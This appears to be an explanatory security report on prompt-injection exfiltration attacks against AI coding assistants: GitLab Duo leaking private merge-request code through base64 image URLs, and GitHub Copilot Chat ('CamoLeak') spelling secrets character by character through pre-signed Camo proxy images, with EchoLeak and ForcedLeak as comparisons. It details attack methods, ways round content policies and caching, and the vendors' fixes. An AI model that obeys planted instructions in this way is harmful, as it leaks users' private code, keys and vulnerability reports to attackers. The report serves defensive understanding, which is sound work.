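These groups have the values 27, 6, 21 and 52. The base64 alphabet runs from A to Z, then a to z, then 0 to 9 and two symbols, so these values stand for `b`, `G`, `V` and `0`. `let` becomes `bGV0`.

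For a change of *n* bytes, the length of the encoded text is

4 × ⌈*n* / 3⌉

characters, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A change of 600 bytes, or about 20 short lines of code, makes exactly 200 groups of three bytes and becomes 800 characters. If the attacker's server is `https://pictures.example/`, which has 25 characters, the complete address has 825. A single image can carry it, so the whole change leaves in one request.

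The planted text put the data directly after the slash that follows the server's name, where a file name would normally be. Most of the earlier examples used a query string instead, but this makes little difference because the browser sends the data to the server either way.

The browser has the full address before it makes the request, even though the reply is displayed as it streams in. Under CommonMark, text counts as an HTML tag only once the closing bracket has arrived.

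A computer program can encode text in Base64 without error, but Mayraz's text didn't mention one. The model presumably wrote the 800 characters itself and could have made mistakes. A single wrong character damages at most two bytes, because each character carries only six bits. A missing character does more damage because it shifts all the groups after it, but an attacker who spots the gap can insert a filler character and decode the rest.

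One such error makes a stolen password useless, but a programmer reading stolen code can usually guess the right spelling of a damaged variable name. In the demonstration, Legit Security decoded the text from the browser's request and recovered changes from the private iOS project. The company gives no figures on how accurately Duo encoded them.

### Confidential issues and other effects

Legit Security also argued that an attacker could steal confidential issues, where developers often discuss security flaws before fixing them. In its scenario, a GitLab employee opens a private issue about a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw for which no patch exists yet. The employee later asks Duo about a public page that contains planted text. Duo fetches the issue, encodes it and puts it in an image address. An issue of 2,000 bytes would fit easily, as it becomes 2,668 characters when encoded. The attacker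 could then exploit the flaw before users had any protection.

Legit Security argued that private issues could also be stolen through an image, but did not demonstrate it. The claim is plausible because joaxcar had shown in 2024 that Duo would fetch a private issue on a stranger's instruction and put its text in a link. However, GitLab released its fix for that leak on the day Legit Security sent its report. The documentation from March 2025 also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet for questions about merge requests but the smaller Claude 3 Haiku for questions about issues. The success with merge requests is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that issues could be stolen too.

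Planted text could also mislead the developer directly. Mayraz got Duo to recommend code that included a malicious JavaScript package. According to Legit Security, Duo could also describe a dangerous link as safe, which might lead the user to a fake login page, or tell a reviewer that a malicious merge request was harmless. These attacks need neither access to private code nor an image, so blocking outside images would not prevent them. They work only if the developer acts on Duo's answer, for instance by installing the package or entering a password.

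### What the attack required

The victim had to be signed in to GitLab, have access to the private merge request and ask Duo about a page that contained the planted text. The question didn't have to mention the private project, and the victim didn't have to click anything in the reply. According to the documentation from March 2025, questions about merge requests worked only in GitLab's web interface and only for customers on the Ultimate plan with the Duo Enterprise add-on. This limited the number of possible victims, but customers who pay for such a plan are likely to have private code worth stealing.

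The attacker needed an account, a public project to post in, a server to receive the image request and wording that Duo would follow. The attacker also needed the exact address of a private merge request. Its number is easy to guess, since GitLab numbers each project's merge requests from 1, and the planted text in the demonstration used number 1. The names of the owner and the project are harder to guess. A former employee or contractor would know them, and an outsider might find them in a public issue or log file that mentions the private project. Mayraz knew both names because he had created the private project himself.

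The planted text had to include the private project's address, so the attack had to be targeted. It could steal code only if a developer with access to that project asked Duo about the page containing the text. The attacker therefore had to choose a public page that such developers would visit. A company that publishes some of its code and keeps the rest private would be a natural target, since the same people often work on both.

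Legit Security wrote that one wording "reliably triggered the vulnerability", but did not say how many times it had tried that wording or how often the whole attack worked. For the attack to work, Duo had to follow the planted text, use the reading tool, encode the change and write a valid image tag. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole attack would work about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). joaxcar's injections had worked about one time in three the year before, but on different tasks and with an earlier version of Duo, so that figure is a poor guide to this attack. GitLab did confirm the HTML flaw and accept the prompt injection as a security issue, so there is little doubt that the attack worked.

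## April and May 2025: GitLab limits links and images to trusted domains

GitLab stopped the attack by making the chat window check the addresses in Duo's replies against a short list of trusted domains before displaying them. Duo could still read a stranger's comment and follow an instruction in it, but if its reply included an image on the stranger's server, the developer's browser no longer requested it.

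GitLab made the change in merge request 52 of duo-ui, the component library it uses to build the chat window. It released the change in version 8.12.0 on 7 April 2025, 54 days after Legit Security's report of 12 February. Legit Security published the attack 45 days later, on 22 May.

### How the patch works

According to the merge request description for GitLab's *fix*, the new code sanitises links before the chat displays them. The order matters because a browser requests an image as soon as its tag is on the page. If the chat removed the tag afterwards, the browser would already have sent the data.

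Dillon Wheeler, the developer, listed three trusted domains in a commit message in GitLab (2025): `docs.gitlab.com`, GitLab's documentation site; the address of the GitLab installation itself, since many companies run their own copy; and `gitlab.com`, the public site that GitLab runs. Wheeler wrote `gitlab.com` directly into the code and planned to remove it once GitLab's main application passed the installation's address to the chat.

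For a company that runs its own copy of GitLab, `gitlab.com` is an outside website, so an image address there could still carry private code off the company's servers. The code would end up in GitLab's logs rather than an attacker's, which is a much smaller problem, though some companies run their own copy to keep their code off other people's servers.

Willison reported that the patch also contains a function called `isRelativeUrlWithoutEmbeddedUrls()`. A relative address, which is convenient for links within a site, leaves out the domain, and the browser fills in that of the current page. But a relative address can contain a second, complete address, for example one that the site redirects the browser to. Going by its name, the function accepts a relative address only if it contains no second address.

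Take a company whose installation is at the invented address `gitlab.company.example`. The rules would sort the addresses in a reply like this:

| Address in the reply | First server to receive the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.gitlab.com/user/` | GitLab's documentation site | Trusted |
| `https://gitlab.company.example/team/app` | The company's installation | Trusted |
| `/team/app/-/issues/5` | The company's installation | Trusted |
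| `/go?to=https://pictures.example/bGV0` | The company's installation | Not trusted |
| `https://pictures.example/bGV0` | The outsider's server | Not trusted |

The address that starts with `/go` looks local, but if the company's server had a redirect page there, the browser would go on to `pictures.example` and deliver the data. According to Wheeler, the check does not change any link to a trusted domain, so a complete `gitlab.com` address containing a second address might still pass. That would be a weakness only if some page on `gitlab.com` forwarded the request to the second address.

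GitLab's description of the merge request mentions links but not images, and none of its test prompts includes a request for an image. The evidence that the patch covers images comes from outside GitLab. Legit Security wrote that Duo no longer renders tags such as `<img>` and `<form>` that point to outside domains, and that its attack had stopped working. Willison also described the new function as applying to links and images.

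### What GitLab tested

Most of the test prompts are requests for Duo to write links to Google and other websites as HTML tags, Markdown or bare addresses, inside and outside code blocks. The check should leave an address inside a code block intact, because it is sample text that a developer may want to copy, but the same address outside the block is a working link. If the check and the browser identify different end points for a block, a working link could pass as sample code.

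Several prompts therefore open a piece of code with a backtick but never close it, and one mixes backticks with backslashes. Such malformed text is a realistic test because Mayraz's planted text also had broken markup around the image tag.

Another of GitLab's prompts closely matches joaxcar's 2024 attack on private issues. Both name Duo's issue-reading tool and tell Duo to summarize an issue at a given address, replace the spaces in the summary, and put it in a link to the same example domain. joaxcar's version hid the link's address behind an innocent-looking label, while GitLab's leaves it visible. GitLab's description doesn't mention joaxcar, and the similarity alone doesn't show that the prompt came from that report.

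GitLab had already released a fix for joaxcar's attack, but it still thought it worth testing whether the chat would display such a link.

It is also unclear whether work on merge request 52 began before or after Legit Security's report. Wheeler probably opened it well before April, because GitLab numbers a project's merge requests in the order people open them, and two others in version 8.12.0 are numbered 111 and 112.

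The commit history shows that Wheeler's change conflicted with someone else's change to the main chat file. After resolving the conflict, Wheeler needed a further commit to restore the trusted addresses.

### When installations received the fix

A new version of duo-ui protects users only once GitLab's main application adopts it. GitLab raised the minimum duo-ui version the application requires from 8.10.0 to 8.14.0 in an update that lists library releases dated 24 April. The update was therefore finished no earlier than that day, at least 17 days after the patched library came out. The old setting also allowed later 8.x versions, so the application could in principle have picked up the patch sooner, but such projects normally fix the exact version in a separate file.

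GitLab.com runs new code before the monthly releases that other installations use, so it probably received the patch in late April or early May. Legit Security had demonstrated the attack on GitLab.com and reported on 22 May that it no longer worked.

For companies that run their own installations, the first monthly release after the update was GitLab 18.0, on 15 May. A company that upgraded immediately would have had the patch a week before Legit Security published the attack. According to Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft*, GitLab had not disclosed whether version 18 fixed the security problems. The dates of the library updates suggest that it did, at least for outside images.

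Version 17.11 was already in use before the update, since GitLab released the first patches for it on 23 April. GitLab was still issuing security fixes for 17.11 and 17.10 in May, but neither its patch releases of 21 May, the day before the disclosure, nor those of 11 June list any change to Duo Chat or duo-ui. Some companies with fully patched copies of these older versions may therefore still have been vulnerable when the attack became public.

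Their administrators had little to alert them. Each of joaxcar's two reports from 2024 had led to an entry in the CVE catalogue and an item in GitLab's release notes, but the release notes of 23 April, 21 May and 11 June contain no such item for Mayraz's attack. The June notes do list a different "HTML injection" flaw, CVE-2025-4278, in GitLab's search page. It has a severity score of 8.7 and could let an attacker take over an account.

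### The dispute over GitLab's position

Early press reports and Legit Security's current page disagree about whether GitLab accepted prompt injection as a security issue. CSO Online's *Prompt injection flaws in GitLab Duo highlights risks in AI assistants* reported that GitLab had fixed the HTML problem but did not regard the other injections as security issues, because they did not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. Techzine, which drew on Dark Reading, gave the same account. Legit Security now writes that GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and confirmed it had fixed both problems.

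Legit Security seems to have revised its text after the first reports. CSO Online quoted a sentence from the researchers that begins "GitLab patched the HTML injection, which is great". That sentence is not on the current page, where Legit Security instead concludes that GitLab "has since patched both the HTML and prompt injection vectors". GitLab may have changed its position, or Legit Security may have corrected a misunderstanding.

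If the press reports were right, GitLab departed from its earlier practice. In 2024 it had treated joaxcar's hidden text as a security flaw, even though the demonstrations stole no data and ran no code.

The only patch that Legit Security describes, merge request 52, checks addresses after the model has written its reply. It should stop Duo from presenting a working link to a fake login page, since that page would be on an outside domain. It does not stop Duo from giving bad advice that contains no address, such as a recommendation to install a malicious package.

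GitLab's documentation is also more cautious than the statement that it patched the prompt injection. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists issues, comments and merge request descriptions as places where attackers can put commands. Elsewhere, GitLab warns that Duo's guardrails, which include structured prompts, context boundaries and filters, "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities". GitLab may well have made Mayraz's particular wording less effective, but planted text remains a risk.

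GitLab's reasoning, as reported by the press, depends on the word "directly". A developer who installs a malicious package on Duo's advice gives the attacker code execution, even though a person made the final decision. GitLab could reply that any assistant sometimes gives bad advice and that reviewers remain responsible for what they accept. That defence is fair for ordinary errors, but it is weaker when the author of a merge request can control Duo's assessment of it, because reviewers use Duo partly to find problems they might miss themselves.

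### How a trusted domain can leak data

A list of trusted domains works only if none of them passes data to outsiders and they all stay under the control of trusted owners. In 2023, Google's Bard was vulnerable because outsiders could run programs on a trusted domain. Two attacks published in 2025 exploited other weaknesses in such lists.

In June, the security firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's emails and office documents. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the human recipient, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injection did not catch them. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email together with private material, followed the instructions, and put the most sensitive information it could find into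 an image address.

Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its replies, but it missed a less common form of Markdown that puts the address on a separate line. The page also had a Content Security Policy (CSP), but it allowed Microsoft's own SharePoint and Teams domains, and one Teams address would fetch any other address given to it as a parameter. The researchers used that Teams address for the image and put the address of their own server, with the stolen data, in the parameter. The policy allowed the browser's request, and Microsoft's server passed on the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

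GitLab's check for embedded addresses would catch an address of this shape if it were relative. GitLab may also be better protected against unusual Markdown. In its description of the patch, GitLab mentions a change to the DOM, the browser's structured version of the page. By the time text reaches the DOM, every form of Markdown image has become an ordinary image tag, so a check there doesn't need to recognise each form.

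In September, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. The attacker submitted a company's public enquiry form with instructions in the description field. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent collected the email addresses of potential customers and put them into an image URL.

Salesforce's CSP should have blocked the image, but it still allowed `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. Noma Security's researchers bought the domain for about $5 and received the data there. Salesforce later recovered the domain and began restricting its agents' output to a list of trusted addresses.

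GitLab is unlikely to repeat Salesforce's mistake, because its list has only a few domains and it uses them every day. It also hosts its users' websites under `gitlab.io`, a separate domain that is not on the list. A relay like the one in Teams is harder to rule out, because `gitlab.com` is a large application and developers constantly add features to it. Any feature that fetches an outside address on request could undo the protection, even if its developers never think about the chat. GitHub had the same problem with its image proxy, a trusted domain through which the attack on Copilot Chat sent data out.

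### Stricter alternatives

Some developers have chosen narrower rules. An AI module for Drupal, a system for building websites, removes every link and image from AI-written text until an administrator permits a domain. It can also replace a link's visible text with its real address, much as joaxcar had proposed for GitLab. Administrators can trust all subdomains of a site at once, but this brings back Bard's problem if outsiders can use one of those subdomains.

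For the AI Window in its Firefox browser, Mozilla trusts individual addresses rather than whole domains. Mozilla wrote code that finds every address in an AI reply, in Markdown, HTML or plain text, and looks it up in a ledger. The browser must sanitise any address missing from the ledger but can still display the rest of the reply. This makes theft much harder, because adding stolen data to an address produces a new address that isn't in the ledger, even on a familiar domain.

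Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool, which may open only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, praised this design but reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it. An assistant limited to exact addresses can also still leak information through its choice of which ones to open, as Rehberger's test of ChatGPT's image check showed in 2023.

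A rule like this might suit Duo fairly well. Most of the links developers want from Duo lead to issues, files and merge requests that its tools have just looked up, so GitLab could permit those exact addresses. Developers would mainly lose links to outside documentation, most of which the list of trusted domains already excludes.

### Demand for richer replies

GitLab's developers also want Duo to display more. In an issue about making Markdown consistent across the site, GitLab noted that most of its own additions to Markdown, apart from tables and code blocks, did not work in Duo's chat. The features that failed included links to users and groups, and Mermaid diagrams, which GitLab draws from a text description. The chat apparently produced HTML in a different format from the rest of the site, so GitLab's code did not recognise what it should turn into links or diagrams.

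The issue proposes changing either the chat's output or the code that processes it. In October 2025 or later, GitLab released version 12.4.3 of duo-ui, which fixed the call that applies these Markdown features to chat messages. Tables and code blocks carry little risk of a leak, and a link to a user leads to the same site. But a Mermaid diagram can contain links, so GitLab would have to check those addresses too.

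Agentic Chat, which is gradually replacing the classic Duo Chat that Mayraz attacked, will also need the check on trusted domains. *Duo Chat* (tbulva, 2026), a design document on GitLab's website, describes planned "message widgets" that other teams at GitLab can add without changing the new chat's core code. Each widget has a rule for the messages it handles and a component that displays them, for example as a summary of a pipeline. Any component that displays an image or link whose address the model wrote will need the check too.

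GitLab plans to use automated rules that reject forbidden coding patterns before human review, and it could enforce this by adding a rule against displaying an unchecked address. tbulva reports that the chat has too few automated tests and that users have been finding faults such as broken scrolling and missing messages. Users would be much less likely to notice a missing address check, because the chat would appear to work normally.

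## June 2025: the attack on GitHub Copilot Chat through the Camo image proxy

In June 2025, a few weeks after Legit Security published the attack on GitLab Duo, Omer Mayraz found a way to steal private text through GitHub Copilot Chat. The image he had used against Duo would have failed on github.com, because GitHub tells browsers not to load images from outside servers. He got around this rule by using GitHub's own image proxy, Camo, and named the attack CamoLeak. Legit Security published it on 8 October 2025, after GitHub turned off images in the chat.

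CamoLeak sends private text one character at a time. Copilot's reply contains invisible images, each standing for a letter or symbol. As the victim's browser loads them through Camo, the attacker's server receives a request for each one, and the attacker can read the text from the order of the requests.

### A hidden comment in a pull request

Mayraz first wrote an instruction for Copilot in the description of a pull request, where every visitor could see it. He then moved it into an HTML comment, which stays in the source text but doesn't appear on the page. GitHub's documentation presents such comments as a normal way to hide content. According to Legit Security, Copilot followed the hidden instruction too. GitHub still notified the repository's owner about the pull request, but the notification didn't show the hidden text.

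joaxcar had reported a similar problem to GitLab in April 2024, when GitLab's AI features read parts of a comment that the site removed before displaying it. On GitHub the hiding place was an official feature, so a maintainer who came across an HTML comment would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Many projects use them in pull request templates to tell contributors what to write.

Mayraz confirmed with a second account that the instruction affected any user who asked Copilot about the page. His first instruction only made Copilot print "HOORAY". Longer ones also worked, including one that made Copilot recommend a malicious package called Copilotevil.

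In an early version of the theft, Mayraz had Copilot put the contents of a private repository into the address of a link. GitHub's image rule doesn't apply to links, but this version worked only if the victim clicked. To avoid the click, he needed an image that the browser would load.

### Why an ordinary image failed

GitHub adopted a Content Security Policy (CSP) around 2013. The first version restricted scripts but allowed images from any server. By April 2016, the company had cut the list of permitted image sources to nine entries to make it harder to leak data through image addresses (GitHub, 2016).

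GitHub was thinking of an attack called dangling markup, which doesn't involve AI. An outsider exploits a flaw to insert an image tag into a page that someone else will view. The tag has an opening quotation mark before the image's address but no closing one. The browser therefore treats the HTML that follows, up to the next matching quotation mark, as part of the address and sends it to the outsider's server. That HTML may include a secret token that the site uses to check that a form comes from the user.

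Some of the nine entries belonged to other companies. GitHub hired Cure53, the security firm that develops DOMPurify, to look for ways round the policy, and GitHub (2017) described two of its findings about images. The first involved Google Analytics, a service that counts visits to websites. Anyone can open an account with it, and it would record any text that an attacker put in one part of an image address. The second involved Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures. It accepted the address of a substitute picture and passed the request on to that address. GitHub removed both services from its list and began to fetch Gravatar pictures through Camo. Bard's list of allowed addresses had the same kind of weakness in 2023, as did the Teams address in the EchoLeak attack of 2025.

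If Copilot wrote an image tag pointing to Mayraz's server, as Duo had, the policy would therefore stop the victim's browser from requesting the image.

The 2016 list allowed every address under `githubusercontent.com`, including Camo's. GitHub also serves user-uploaded files from that domain, but an image stored there would be of little use to a thief because only GitHub would see the requests for it. Camo was useful because it requests images from outside servers.

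### How Camo signs and fetches images

GitHub built Camo in 2010 to stop browsers from displaying a warning when an encrypted page contained an image from an unencrypted server. Users often put such images in comments and README files (the introductory pages of projects). In *Sidejack Prevention Phase 3* (2010), GitHub announced that it would rewrite the image addresses so that the pictures came through its own servers. According to GitHub's *Proxying User Images*, the company later extended this to images from encrypted servers, partly to keep information about readers' browsers from outsiders.

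GitHub signs every address that it wants Camo to fetch. The signature is an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code and check it, but without the key nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new message. The standard formula is

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

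*m* is the message (the image address), and *K* is the secret key, padded to a fixed length. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if the text changes at all. The two pads are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins two values end to end.

An outside image in a comment or README passes through these steps:

1. GitHub finds the image's address in the Markdown and computes its HMAC.
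2. GitHub replaces the address with a new one at `camo.githubusercontent.com`, which contains the HMAC and the original address in base16.
3. A reader's browser requests the new address, which the CSP allows.
4. Camo decodes the original address, recomputes the HMAC with the secret key and compares the two codes.
5. If they match, Camo fetches the image from the outside server and sends it to the reader. If they don't, it fetches nothing.

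According to GitHub's instructions for the open-source version of Camo, the proxy by default accepts images of up to 5,242,880 bytes (5 MB), waits up to ten seconds and follows at most four redirects. It also checks that the file is a permitted type of image. The instructions say that GitHub signs addresses so that it can clear stored copies, ban images or limit the rate of requests. They don't mention preventing data theft, which later became a reason to rely on the signature.

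GitHub's example from 2017 uses a Gravatar picture. The signed address contains a 40-character code beginning `cc0d9baf`, then a slash and a longer string that encodes the original address. The first 16 characters of that string, `68747470733a2f2f`, decode to `https://`.

Suppose Copilot has read the word `let` in a private file and tries to send it to the invented server `pictures.example`. It could write `https://pictures.example/let` in base16, but it would also need the address's 40-character code, which it can't compute without GitHub's key. A random guess would be right with probability 1 in 16⁴⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Changing an address that GitHub has already signed wouldn't help either, because the code would no longer match.

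The signature therefore stopped the model from putting new data into an address that Camo would fetch, but only because GitHub did not sign the addresses in Copilot's replies. Mayraz found that every image in the chat needed a signature made in advance, which suggests that the replies skipped the rewriting that GitHub applies to comments. If GitHub had also rewritten the replies, it would have signed whatever address the model produced, and Camo would have delivered the stolen text in a single request.

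### One signed address for each character

GitHub will sign almost any outside address if someone submits it in Markdown. Mayraz didn't have to publish the Markdown, because GitHub's programming interface accepts text and returns it with the image addresses already signed. The signature shows only that GitHub processed the address, not that it considered the server trustworthy.

According to GitHub's help page on Camo, anyone who receives a signed address can view the image. The HMAC depends only on the key and the original address, so an address that GitHub had signed for Mayraz remained valid in someone else's chat.

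Mayraz prepared a set of addresses on his own server, one for each letter and symbol that might occur in code or in an issue, and had GitHub sign them all. He listed the signed addresses in the hidden comment, with the character each one represented. In the same comment, he asked Copilot to play a small game in which it drew the private text as "ASCII art" made of images. To write `let`, Copilot had to copy the addresses for `l`, `e` and `t`, in that order.

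The browser requested the three images from Camo, which verified their signatures. Camo then fetched the original images from Mayraz's server, which logged requests for `l`, `e` and `t`. The server answered each request with a transparent one-pixel image, so the images were invisible in the reply.

Each address was fixed before the victim opened the page and contained nothing secret. The private text determined only which addresses Copilot used and in what order, and a signature on a single address can't protect against that. A company monitoring its network would have seen little to worry about, since the victim's browser contacted only GitHub, as it does for any README with outside images.

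When GitHub considered a related question in 2017, it reasoned that an attacker couldn't insert a Camo address "unless you know the entire URL before it was injected". This holds for dangling markup, where the address includes part of a page that the attacker hasn't seen. In CamoLeak, the attacker knew every address in full. GitHub's reasoning did not allow for a tool like Copilot, which read the secret on the victim's side and picked the matching addresses for the attacker.

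Researchers had already used this method on ChatGPT. In 2023, Johann Rehberger spelled out "hi" with two fixed image addresses that had passed OpenAI's safety check. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) describes an attack on a different feature, which let ChatGPT open web pages. ChatGPT opened only addresses that appeared in the user's prompt, so that attackers could not make it add private data to an address. Schwartzman hid six addresses in a long piece of code, one for each age range from under 10 to 50–60, and told ChatGPT to open the one that fitted the user. The address it opened revealed the user's approximate age. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme judged the report "non applicable".

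Mayraz's main contribution was finding a supply of fixed addresses that GitHub's policy allowed. GitHub relied on the signature to keep outsiders from using Camo freely, but the signature also guaranteed that these addresses would work.

### How much data each image carries

If Copilot can choose among *N* addresses, each choice carries log₂ *N* bits. With 64 addresses, enough for the capital and small letters, the digits and two symbols, each request carries

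log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

At 6 bits per request, a 20-character key takes 20 requests and carries 120 bits, while a 500-character issue takes 500 requests and carries 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. Ordinary writing also has spaces and punctuation, and code uses more symbols. A set of 96 addresses would cover the 95 printable ASCII characters and the line break, at about 6.6 bits per request. Legit Security doesn't give the size of Mayraz's set.

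In the Duo attack, one image address could hold a whole code change. A 600-byte change became 800 characters of base64 and went out in a single request. With 64 Camo addresses, sending the same change would take 800 requests. With 96 addresses, Copilot could skip the base64 and send the change directly in 600 requests.

Reply length is a more serious limit than the number of requests. An original address such as `https://pictures.example/l` has 26 characters, which become 52 in base16. Camo's domain, the 40-character code and the slashes bring the signed address to 128 characters, all of which Copilot has to write to send one letter. The table compares the two methods without counting the Markdown around each image or anything added to the end of the address.

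| Private text | Images through Camo | Characters of Camo addresses | Length of one direct address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-character key | 20 | 2,560 | 53 |
| 500-character issue | 500 | 64,000 | 693 |
| 600-character code change | 600 | 76,800 | 825 |
| 3,000-character file | 3,000 | 384,000 | 4,025 |

At an assumed writing speed of 200 characters a second, the key would take the model about 13 seconds, the issue more than five minutes, and the file over half an hour. The reply would probably reach the model's length limit long before the end of the file. Legit Security's video of the full attack lasts about four minutes, which is consistent with a slow method.

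An attacker could halve the number of images by preparing an address for every pair of characters, but that would require 64², or 4,096, addresses. At about 130 characters each, they would take up more than half a million characters in the hidden comment, far too many to be practical. Addresses for the 64 single characters take up only 8,192 characters.

The low capacity matters less if the attacker wants something short. Schwartzman's six addresses carried at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, which was enough for an age range. An attacker could ask Copilot whether a private project uses a certain vulnerable package and have it load one image for yes and another for no. Because an assistant can search and summarise, it can pick out the few characters that matter before it sends anything, which makes a slow leak much more useful.

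A cap on the number of images would have hindered the theft of longer text. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt when Schwartzman tested it. With the same limit and one character per address, an attacker would need two prompts to steal a 20-character key and 50 to steal a 500-character issue. Mayraz succeeded in stealing the text of an issue, which suggests that Copilot Chat had no limit that low.

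### Repeated letters and stored copies

Browsers and proxies keep copies of images to avoid fetching them again, which would have garbled Mayraz's message. For example, `password` contains the letter `s` twice. If the browser already had the image for `s`, it might not request it again, and the attacker would receive `pasword`. A longer text would lose much more, since each letter might arrive only once.

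Camo could cause the same loss even if the browser repeated its request. GitHub sends images through a content delivery network, a group of servers that keep copies close to readers. If one of these servers had a copy of the image, it could answer without contacting the outside server. Once the first victim's requests had left copies there, the next victim's requests might not reach the outside server.

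Mayraz dealt with this by having Copilot add a new random number to the end of each Camo address, so neither the browser nor the network had a copy of the image under that address. Camo still accepted these addresses even though they are signed to prevent changes, probably because the HMAC covers only the original image address, according to Camo's instructions. A number added after the signed parts changes neither the original address nor its code, so the check still succeeds.

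If Copilot had put the private text where the random number went, the attacker would never have received it. The text would have reached GitHub's servers, but Camo requests only the original address from the outside server, without the addition. Camo's documentation supports this reading, though Legit Security doesn't discuss it.

GitHub's help page describes another way to avoid old copies. It advises people whose images change often to have their servers send a `no-cache` instruction with each image. An attacker could do this too, because they control the server, but Legit Security mentions only the random numbers.

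### Images that arrive out of order

Legit Security says that the browser renders the images in order, but the attacker sees the order in which Camo's requests arrive. That order can differ because a browser can load many images at once and one request may take longer than another. If the requests for `l` and `e` changed places, the attacker would read `let` as `elt`.

The model's writing speed may have helped the letters arrive in order. If the chat displayed images while the reply was arriving, the browser would have requested each one as soon as Copilot finished writing its address. At 200 characters a second, the requests would have been more than half a second apart, usually long enough to preserve their order. If the chat waited for the whole reply, the requests would have gone out close together. Legit Security doesn't report how often letters arrived in the wrong order.

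An attacker can remove the uncertainty by preparing a separate address for each character in each position. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo did this in an attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from changing the addresses it opened, so Babo supplied one for every letter and digit, and then numbered versions to preserve the order. He reported the attack on 26 September 2025, twelve days before Legit Security published CamoLeak, so he probably had the idea independently of Mayraz.

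Numbered addresses would also solve the problem of stored copies, since the browser would never request the same one twice. But the number of addresses needed grows with the length of the text. With 64 possible symbols, a 20-character key needs 20 × 64, or 1,280, addresses, and a 500-character issue needs 32,000. Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of Babo's attack, but doesn't say how long the stolen texts were.

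### Copying errors

Language models don't copy text reliably, and each Camo address contains a long, meaningless string. Schwartzman had a related problem in a second attack on ChatGPT, which sent a postal code digit by digit. ChatGPT had to choose a different address for each digit and cut it to a length that depended on the digit's value. It often got this wrong, so Schwartzman added a short program for ChatGPT to run that worked out the addresses, and ChatGPT then only had to open them.

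Copilot had the simpler task of looking up each character and copying the address next to it. Legit Security published no error rates, so the following figures are only an illustration. If Copilot copied each address correctly 99% of the time and the errors were independent, it would send a 20-character key without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A 500-character issue would arrive complete less than 1% of the time, with five characters missing on average.

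Camo's check makes such errors easier for the attacker to handle. If Copilot miscopies a character of the signed part, the HMAC no longer matches and Camo fetches nothing, so that letter goes missing. The attacker gets a wrong letter only if Copilot picks another valid address from the set. In the Duo attack, by contrast, a mistake in the base64 text reached the attacker and damaged the decoded code.

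An issue is still readable with a few letters missing, and a key is short enough to repair. If a 40-character secret is missing one character, there are 40 places where it could belong and perhaps 64 symbols to try in each, or 2,560 candidates at most. A program could test these quickly unless the service blocked repeated attempts. The attacker can also leave the hidden comment in place and compare the results when the next user asks about the page.

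### What Mayraz stole in the demonstrations

In his main demonstration, Mayraz got Copilot to read the description of a zero-day vulnerability from an issue in a private project and send it out through Camo, without the user clicking anything. Legit Security had warned of this danger after the Duo attack but had demonstrated only the theft of code changes. An attacker may be able to exploit a flaw using only a few hundred characters that name the faulty function and explain how to trigger it.

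He also had Copilot search the victim's entire codebase for the term `AWS_KEY` and send out what it found. AWS is Amazon Web Services, which rents computers and storage to companies. An AWS access key normally has a 20-character identifier and a 40-character secret, so a thief would need 60 images to steal both. Depending on the key's permissions, the thief could then read the company's stored data or run up large bills.

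The search meant that the attacker needed less inside knowledge than in the attack on Duo, where the planted text had to contain the exact address of a private merge request. A search for a common variable name can find a key even if the attacker doesn't know which file or project contains it, so the same hidden comment could work on many victims. Legit Security doesn't say whether the comment had to name the private project with the zero-day issue.

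SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reported that Mayraz was able to leak AWS keys and zero-day bugs. Legit Security says only that Copilot sent out the search result in the test involving AWS keys, without specifying whether that result was a working key, a dummy value or a line of code that mentioned a key. The method would work the same way in each case.

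The title of Legit Security's article mentions private source code. Copilot could put code into a link, as the early version showed, and the image method could spell out code too. However, it needs 128 characters of reply for every character stolen, so it suits a password or a short function much better than a whole repository. An attacker who wanted more would have to spread the theft over many replies or persuade the victim to click a link.

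## August 2025 onwards: GitHub turns images off in Copilot Chat

GitHub stopped CamoLeak by removing images from Copilot Chat's replies. Mayraz found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it through HackerOne. GitHub told him on 14 August that it had fixed the problem, and Legit Security published the attack on 8 October. Legit Security describes no change to what Copilot reads, so text planted in a hidden comment may still reach the model.

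### Why removing images worked

Mayraz's images had passed both the Content Security Policy (CSP) and Camo's signature check because each checked only one image address at a time, and it was the order of the requests that revealed the stolen text.

If the chat displays no images, the browser doesn't request any. Copilot may still follow the planted text and write out 20 Camo addresses to spell a 20-character key, but the attacker's server receives nothing. The fix works regardless of the instructions in the planted text, and it would also work if someone found another relay on a domain that GitHub's policy allows, as researchers had done with Google's and Microsoft's domains.

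Users lost fairly little. GitHub describes the chat's replies as code, suggestions and explanations, which don't usually need pictures. But Copilot can't show the screenshot from a bug report in its summary, for example, so the user has to open the report.

GitHub does not seem to have turned images in replies back on. A September 2026 version of its guide to the chat on github.com mentions images only as something users can attach to their questions. GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) announced in July that the chat accepts pictures and PDFs, but users send these to the model. A stranger's screenshot could contain planted text, but attaching it doesn't make the browser load an address that the model wrote.

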